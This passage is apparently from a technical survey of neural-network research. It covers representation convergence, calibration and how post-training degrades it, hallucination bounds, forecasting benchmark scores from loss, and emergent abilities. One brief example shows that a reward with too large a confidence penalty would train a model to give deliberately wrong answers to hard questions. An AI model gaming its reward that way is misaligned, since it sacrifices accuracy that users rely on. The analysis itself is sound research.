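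*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the local and global measures in this comparison also differ in another way, because the local one ignores distances and the global ones use them. The paper tests a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the samples by the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links that two models share. After the correction for chance, this overlap also tended to grow with model capacity. When the shared links had to match in length too, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

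The result supports the view that models agree more on which samples belong together than on how far apart the samples are. It is weaker evidence for agreement at large scales, because a minimum spanning tree always links each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these local links make up at least half of the tree.

### From geometry to outputs

Papyan and colleagues infer from the symmetry of neural collapse that every pair of classes should be equally prone to confusion, but image classifiers typically confuse cats with dogs far more often than cats with trucks. The geometry fixes the boundaries between classes, and whether a network misclassifies a new image depends on where the image falls relative to them. The inference would hold if new images scattered equally in all directions around their class means. However, a picture of an unfamiliar cat is more likely to land near the dog mean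 than the truck mean, even if all three means are equally far apart.

Two networks can therefore have the same geometry and make mistakes on different inputs. Hui and colleagues note that one could construct a network that collapses perfectly on its training images and answers at random on new ones. The free-variable argument also predicts the same simplex for a network that has memorised random labels.

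Shared neighbourhoods are more informative because they show which inputs the models represent as similar, but they do not determine the models' answers. Two models might both place a photograph of a wolf near photographs of dogs and foxes, yet one model's final layer could label it a dog and the other's a fox.

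## Is good calibration a law of trained networks?

The probabilities a network attaches to its answers might indicate how often those answers are right, which its internal geometry does not. A network is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80 percent of the answers given a probability of 0.8 are correct. If trained networks were calibrated in general, that would be an unusually simple law, with no constants to fit, and people could use it without looking inside the network.

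### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a network's predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the chosen answer. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the fraction of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Here is an example with 100 predictions:

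| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

The result depends on how we choose the bins. If we merge the first two, their average confidence is 0.72 and their accuracy is 0.70, because underconfidence in one offsets overconfidence in the other. The calibration error then drops to 0.035. Bins with too few predictions raise the measured error, even for a perfectly calibrated network. If such a network gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and each bin holds one prediction, the gap is 0.3 for a right answer and 0.7 for a wrong one, so the measured error averages 0.42. With 10 predictions per bin it averages 0.11, and with 1,000 about 0.01.

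### A trend that reversed

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared the older, five-layer LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet made fewer mistakes, but its calibration error was 16.5 percent, against 4.9 percent for LeNet. Calibration error also grew when the team increased only the depth or only the width of a ResNet, and it fell with stronger weight decay.

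The overconfidence developed late in training, when the ResNet was lowering its training loss mainly by raising its confidence. During this period, its loss on new images rose even though its error rate on them fell from 29 to 27 percent.

Temperature scaling, a correction with a single constant, removed most of the miscalibration. It divides a network's scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, *T* = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 without changing the chosen answer. Fitting *T* on held-out images cut the ResNet's calibration error to 1.3 percent.

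Four years later, the trend toward overconfidence had largely disappeared. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. A large vision transformer had a calibration error of 1.7 percent, against 1.0 percent for a small one, but it also misclassified far fewer images. On distorted images, larger models were better calibrated in most families. Increasing the pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images had no consistent effect. Size and data therefore do not determine calibration, and the team suspected that architecture matters more.

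Some of these comparisons depend on how the predictions are binned. Within one model family, Minderer and colleagues found that the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Sampling noise inflates the measured calibration error, but less so for more accurate models. Their main analysis had about 400 images per bin. With bins of that size, chance alone produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.02 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.009 at 95 percent, which is similar to the calibration errors of the best models.

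They also found that, across many test sets, the calibration error of some families was close to a power of their classification error. This regularity looks more like a law, but the constants differed between families, and other families did not fit as well.

Larger language models seemed to be better calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and with worked examples in the prompt. But it depended heavily on format. The models were well calibrated when the question listed lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical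 Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when the models gave their answers an average probability of 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55 percent.

### Why training should produce calibration

Networks learn probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, or log loss. If an answer is right 70 percent of the time and a model gives it probability *p*, the average loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This is 0.76 at *p* = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.61 at *p* = 0.7. A loss whose average is lowest at the true probability is called proper.

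Minimizing a proper loss guarantees calibration only if the model can represent the true probabilities, which real models rarely can. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with two equally common classes. The first is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest loss is badly calibrated. Always predicting 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

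The condition that does guarantee calibration is weaker than finding the true probabilities. Suppose that a model's answers with confidence 0.7 are right only 60 percent of the time. Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 would lower the log loss on those questions by 0.023 nats. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is nearly calibrated exactly when no gradual correction of this kind, applied to its outputs alone, would lower the loss much. For squared error, if *g* is the most that any such correction could save, then

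(calibration error)² ≤ *g* ≤ 2 × (calibration error)

This result uses a smooth version of calibration error that doesn't require bins. If the possible reduction in loss is at most 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

The theorem holds in both directions, so it restates calibration as a property of the loss. Błasiok and colleagues offer only informal arguments for the claim that training real networks leaves no simple correction that would lower the loss. A deep network can represent such a correction with a few extra layers, so ordinary training would probably have found it.

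The theory also explains the reversal. Calibration requires that no correction would lower the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. Developers trained the older image classifiers on small datasets for many passes, until the two losses diverged. They train large language models on most of the text only once or a few times, so the losses stay close. Extra pretraining data did not help image classifiers, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because developers then fine-tuned nearly all of those models on the same ImageNet photographs.

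### What post-training does

Post-training often replaces log loss with other objectives, and the theory then no longer predicts calibration. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and one of two possible answers is right with probability 0.7. A calibrated model, which gives the two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average. A model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.7 on average, so the reward favours assigning probability 1 to an answer that is wrong 30 percent of the time.

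In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model's calibration error on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The comparison covers one model and does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

The damage to calibration is partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that using the same temperature of 2.5 on three tests largely corrected them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a small pretrained model as a guide reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 percent.

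Measuring a model's confidence on a multiple-choice test requires only the probability of one token. In open-ended answers, a model can express the same meaning in many ways, and pretraining does not score meanings directly. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence in Paris is 0.7.

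They argue that log loss can produce this kind of calibration too. If answers with confidence 0.7 are right only 60 percent of the time, making every phrasing of those answers less likely would lower the loss. But a model writes one token at a time, so it can apply this correction only if it can estimate from the question alone how likely it is to reach each answer. Calibration should therefore appear in pretrained models on questions where this estimate is easy. It may fail after training with a loss that is not proper, or when the model has to reason before settling on an answer. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss, but their extension of this result to real training is partly conjecture.

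More than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, agreed with these predictions. Nearly all pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, most of them overconfident. In one family, the pretrained model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than whether a model was post-trained. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO gave the worst calibration of the four methods it compared.

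Size had no noticeable effect on the pretrained models' calibration, whereas Kadavath's team had found a trend with size. Small models may have had more trouble with lettered options.

On mathematics, even pretrained models became poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first, because they were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. For example, if 30 of 50 samples agree, the confidence is 0.6 while the accuracy is close to 1. The theory predicted that calibration would fail here, but not that the models would be underconfident.

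Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how often a model would give each final answer. Where the add-on learned this easily, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test doesn't require the correct answers, so a researcher can run it before grading the model's answers. The scaling law for loss lacks this kind of advance warning, though the evidence for the test so far covers only one model family on one set of problems.

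### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, largely by rewarding answers that a program can check. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes the resulting models as systematically overconfident. If the objective is to blame, a reward that also scores confidence properly should help. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) discusses one proposed by Damani and colleagues, in which the model writes down a confidence *p* with its answer:

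reward = *c* − λ(*c* − *p*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer that is right with probability *q*, the average reward is highest when *p* = *q*. With λ = 1, that maximum is *q*², so the reward still favours answers that are more likely to be right. With λ = 2, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right earns −0.12 on average even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. Too large a penalty would therefore train a model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions.

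*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin* considers this way of combining the two goals brittle and requires only that a model give more confidence to partial solutions that are more likely to succeed. Another obstacle is that the confidences models write down tend to collapse to a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that this narrow range limits what reinforcement learning can explore, and reports better calibration on 16 benchmarks after a fine-tuning step that widens the range.

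It also matters when the model estimates its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate its confidence twice, first before reasoning, that it can solve the question, and then afterwards, that its particular answer is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence expressed both during the reasoning and in the answer. The improvements are self-reported, but the results fit the theory, because changing the objective changed the calibration.

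### Calibrated models and false statements

A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that good calibration in pretraining makes some of them unavoidable. For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but a date drawn from it is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

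Their general argument turns a language model into a classifier. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and its test is an equal mix of true statements from the training distribution and random false ones. They prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − *V*/*E* − δ

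where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. For birthdays, *V*/*E* is about 1/364. If the classifier is wrong 10 percent of the time and δ is negligible, at least 19.7 percent of the model's statements are false. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities of those statements would lower the loss.

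The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives a rough estimate of how many never appear. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

A model that always answers "I don't know" satisfies the bound without making false statements, because its δ is large when its output no longer resembles the training text. Calibration in this argument means matching the distribution of text, which is different from having confidence that matches accuracy. A post-trained model could answer only when its confidence is high and be right as often as that confidence implies. The bound therefore does not show that a model must make false statements for its confidence to match its accuracy.

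Kalai and colleagues argue that such statements persist after post-training because of how benchmarks score answers. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75 percent confidence. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is more optimistic. The two positions are compatible because the bound falls as the training text covers more of the facts.

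### An average over questions

Trained networks are reliably well calibrated when training has nearly minimised a proper loss on questions like those the model will face. Even then, calibration is a property of groups of answers, not of single ones. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes.

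The grouping can also hide differences between subjects. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to its answers on 50 history questions and 50 law questions, and gets 45 of the history questions and 35 of the law questions right. It is calibrated on the mixture, but a lawyer who relied on it would get wrong answers 30 percent of the time instead of the expected 20 percent.

Kadavath's team found a similar problem when they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on trivia, the subject used in training, but often poorly calibrated elsewhere. On a story-completion test they were uniformly too low. A developer who changes the questions therefore has to measure calibration again, even if the network stays the same.

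## Why does loss predict specific tasks poorly?

Developers can forecast a model's average loss quite well, but their customers want to know whether the model will answer medical questions or write working code. Predicting a test score from a compute budget takes three steps. First, a scaling law predicts pretraining loss from compute. Second, another relation uses that loss to predict the probability that the model gives to the right answers on a particular test. Third, a scoring rule converts those probabilities into a score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. Most of the difficulty is in the second and third steps.

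### What an average hides

Suppose a change in a model's behaviour affects one token in ten million and adds 5 nats to the loss on that token. The mean loss rises by only 0.0000005 nats, but the token's probability falls by a factor of 148, for example from 0.9 to 0.006. If the token is the first word of a refusal, a model that used to refuse some rare kind of request now almost always complies.

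This change is too small to detect in the mean with any fitted law. Lourie and colleagues' best forecasts for small models were typically off by 0.0045 bits per character, thousands of times more than this change. Loss also normally fluctuates far more than this within a training run. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the last ten saved checkpoints of one model and found that its loss on the right answers had a standard deviation of 0.0056 bits per byte on CommonsenseQA and 0.0115 on Winogrande, two sets of common-sense questions.

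An average can also hide differences that affect many tokens. For example, two models could each have a mean loss of 2 nats over two tokens. One has a loss of 2 on both, so it gives each token a probability of 0.14. The other has losses of 0.5 and 3.5, so it gives them probabilities of 0.61 and 0.03. On a task that depends mainly on the first token, the second model will do much better.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, found that some published models had the same average loss but different scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems. The team measured the loss on text from the tasks themselves, so choosing more relevant text is not enough to make loss predict task scores well.

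### From probabilities to a score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy to see where its connection with compute weakens. They used five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and the models' results at four stages:

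1. The logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions.
2. The probability itself. This ranks the models in the same order as its logarithm, so the rank correlation does not change.
3. The right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. Only about 40 percent of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
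4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 otherwise. The correlations fell further.

The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The large drop occurs when the wrong options enter the calculation. For example, a model might give the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. A law that predicts only the right answer's probability would give 0.4 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

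Schaeffer and colleagues found that wrong options usually gain probability with scale too, presumably because larger models learn what a plausible answer looks like. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. A model's loss on a question can therefore fall even as its answer changes from right to wrong. For example, if more training raises the right answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and a wrong answer's from 0.0005 to 0.02, the loss on the right answer falls by 2.3 nats, but the wrong answer is now more likely than the right one.

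A smoother score doesn't restore what the comparison with wrong options has lost. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the model's shares and the correct answer, correlated with compute somewhat better than accuracy did. But it was no better than the right answer's share, from which it is calculated. (Smoother scores matter more for the question of why some abilities seem to appear suddenly.)

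These correlations describe single questions, and a benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of them, which cancels much of the random fluctuation. But even if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every question, its accuracy could be 100 percent or zero, depending on how it divides the other 0.6 among the wrong options. Forecasting the benchmark score therefore requires some knowledge of the strongest wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option, but leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

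*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change task performance substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same, which makes it harder to compare models from different developers.

### How often do scores follow a trend?

Some tasks do improve smoothly as the loss falls. In the best cases, the score *y* follows

*y* = *a* e^(*cx*) + *b*

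where *x* is the loss on held-out text and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. If *c* is known, plotting *y* against e^(*cx*) gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 (39 percent) followed the line closely. On the other 28, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or improved abruptly.

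The 39 percent figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, and scores on the same task can follow a different trend in another collection. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre's results with those from 200 checkpoints released by Magnusson and colleagues. The trends clearly differed on three of the ten tasks that both teams had tested. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences.

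Magnusson's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. Gadre's models covered a wider range and did show a trend. Some tasks that seem to follow no law may therefore just have been measured over too narrow a range.

The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Gadre's team had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On CoQA, which tests conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text. When Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text, but the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss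 on code.

This is likely because C4's makers filtered out most code, while RedPajama includes a lot of it. A model trained on RedPajama can therefore reach a given loss on code while scoring worse on English tasks than a C4 model with the same loss. Comparing two models at "equal loss" requires choosing which text to measure the loss on.

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling that McKenzie and colleagues documented in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). It can arise when a habit that lowers the loss on ordinary text leads to the wrong answer on the test. For example, if a prompt asks for a saying that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy", a larger model may do worse because it has memorised the usual ending, "fonder", more firmly. Other researchers have reported U-shaped trends, in which scores fall with scale and then recover.

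### Models trained on the same text

Yet there is also strong evidence that loss and task performance are closely linked. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied more than 6,000 checkpoints and changed one feature of training at a time. They fitted the relation

*L*task = *K*(*L*text − *E*text)^κ + *E*task

where *L*text is the loss on held-out text, *L*task is the loss on the right answers to a test, and each *E* is the lowest loss that the model could reach. *K* and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokeniser or the architecture had little effect, even when the team replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text in a quite different way. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

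A few of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens, show how much the text matters. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value.

| Training text | Model | Average loss on five text collections | Loss on ARC-Easy | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
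| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on text, but one has less than half the other's loss on MMLU. Models with different architectures trained on the same text have much closer task losses, though the two FineWeb-Edu models still differ by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions.

This is compatible with the finding that most task scores don't follow a predictable trend. Mayilvahanan's result suggests that if we plot the score on some task against pretraining loss, all models trained on the same text lie on roughly the same curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that this curve may bend, flatten or turn back. Suppose a developer has trained a model to a loss of 2.5. Another model trained on the same text to the same loss should do about as well on the task, but the developer still can't tell how well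 a model will do at 2.3. In later work on small models, Lourie and colleagues assume that equal loss on the same data means equal capability, even where nobody could have predicted the capability in advance.

For a fixed training text, pretraining loss behaves somewhat like a state variable, because it indicates how well a model will do on the tasks without any record of how the model was trained. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers rather than accuracy, so their result does not cover the comparison with wrong options that determines accuracy. Their Mamba models never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, yet the loss on its right answers followed the curve as closely as it did on other tests.

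A possible exception comes from Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who trained models by gradually adding layers and found that this changed how loss translated into accuracy. An unusual training method might therefore change the relation even if the training text stays the same.

### Forecasting a particular task

One fix is to replace the general loss with a loss on the task. For each of eight multiple-choice tasks, Bhagia and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to the loss on the right answers, then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that loss. They used a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the accuracy of two models with 7 and 13 billion. The small models had the same architecture and mix of training data as the large ones, and took about 1 percent as much compute to train.

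On four tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points. The average error over all eight tasks was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave an average error of more than 30 points.

Some of the remaining error arose before the scoring step. On ARC-Easy, the ladder overestimated the large models' loss on the correct answers by 13 and 16 percent. Before training a large model, developers can partly anticipate which tasks will be forecast poorly by measuring how noisy a small model's loss is across its last checkpoints. Over ten tasks, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the large model's forecast accuracy.

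*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) disputes the need to predict loss as an intermediate step. It reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in compute on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, and it extends the law to other ratios. The ratio may explain part of the disagreement. Bhagia's small models had 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, while the targets had roughly 580 and 380, so a direct formula had to extrapolate in both size and ratio.

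Ge and colleagues measure the loss on 550 examples, mostly from the benchmarks' own validation sets, but give some tokens more weight than others. A small scoring layer, attached to a frozen language model, assigns the weights. They adjust these weights until the weighted loss predicts the benchmark scores of known models through an S-shaped curve. They tested the method on more than 50 open models, using the smaller models in each family to predict the scores of the larger ones. They report a mean squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The weights are specific to an ability and are fitted to benchmark scores, so the method needs models that have already been scored on the benchmark.

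Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead measure a model's next-token predictions on an expert's written solution. For example, they record whether each token of the solution is among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign increasingly high probability to the expert's steps, so these measures can improve while the task score stays at chance. They calculated 80 such measures and used some models' scores on some tasks to fit a way of combining them. On tasks left out of the fitting, the combined measure's ranking of 18 reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

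The team also forecast the final accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, using checkpoints from the first 6 percent of its training. Forecasts from expert solutions had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute, but they were the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks. On HellaSwag, all the fits matched the early checkpoints well (*R*² above 0.9), yet the forecast from loss missed by 9 points and the one from expert solutions by 0.3.

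The most flexible fix is to predict accuracy with a neural network instead of a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained such a network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, using data from 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the accuracies from the first 20 percent of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text, and predicts the rest of each task's accuracy curve.

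The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave those curves the true future loss. The test included model families and an architecture that the network had not seen in training. The network's 80 percent ranges contained the actual score 77.6 percent of the time, so they are a fair measure of its uncertainty. However, these scores often change slowly. Guessing each task's mean score from the training runs would have missed by an average of 5.5 points across the ten groups of tasks that the team lists separately.

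Hu and colleagues argue that the token probabilities help because averaging discards useful information. The benefit appears small, however, since most of the improvement over the S-shaped curves came from using past accuracies. Over the same ten groups, the S-shaped curves had an error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a version of the network given only past accuracies and 1.8 for the full version. A version given both the accuracies and the average token probability did worse than the accuracy-only version, with an error of 2.8 points.

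The predictor has 19.5 million parameters and needs the first fifth of a run to forecast the rest. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to continue an expensive run, but not whether to start one. It also needs far more inputs than an equation of state, which relates only a few variables.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if we could forecast a model's test score perfectly, we would not know how the model behaves on inputs unlike those in the test. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

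Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on new examples of the same kind. The copies also tended to make the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the examples. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most about 73 percent.

The team then tested whether the copies relied on a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if both use the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that takes the shortcut will predict that it does. On such examples, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across the copies. The shortcut works for most of the training examples, so copies that used it and copies that relied more on grammar could reach nearly the same score on the ordinary test.

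*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups of copies lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which are regions of weight space with low loss and higher loss between them. A researcher cannot tell which basin a model is in from its loss alone, and has to compare it with other copies or test it on the unusual sentences.

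A larger model can vary more between fine-tuning runs than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of this variation comes from the limited number of test questions. With unlimited questions, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08, so the larger model's runs differed in quality, while most of the smaller model's variation was chance due to the limited test set. Both models have fewer than 400 million parameters, so these spreads may not carry over to current systems, but a developer can run the same check on any model they can fine-tune several times.

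## Why do some abilities appear abruptly?

Forecasting is hardest when small models show no sign of an ability at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked, and called such abilities emergent. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations (a model with 13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at about 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

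The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

### The effect of the scoring rule

A score can rise sharply without a sharp change in the model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) considers tasks in which every token of the answer must be right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *L* tokens is right with probability *p*^*L*. For ten tokens, increasing *p* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the score from 0.35 to 0.90.

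Suppose that the loss per token halves with each step up in model size. The scores on ten-token answers would be:

| Loss per token | Probability of each right token | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss improves by the same factor at every step, but the last column stays near zero and then climbs. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would nearly always score exactly zero.

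Schaeffer's team checked this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had identified on these tests appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This is weaker evidence if most of the tests use those scores anyway. More direct evidence is that LaMDA models' jumps in multiple-choice accuracy disappeared under the smoother Brier score.

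The jump can still matter to users, because one wrong digit makes an invoice total wrong. But if the scoring rule causes the jump, a developer who can forecast *p* can forecast the jump too. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the scores were still near chance, but they noted that this did not let them predict where the scores would rise. They also doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, since jumps also occur on classification tasks.

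### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. They trained more than 30 models on the same text, with the same tokeniser and architecture, and compared them by pretraining loss rather than by size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters followed the same curves.

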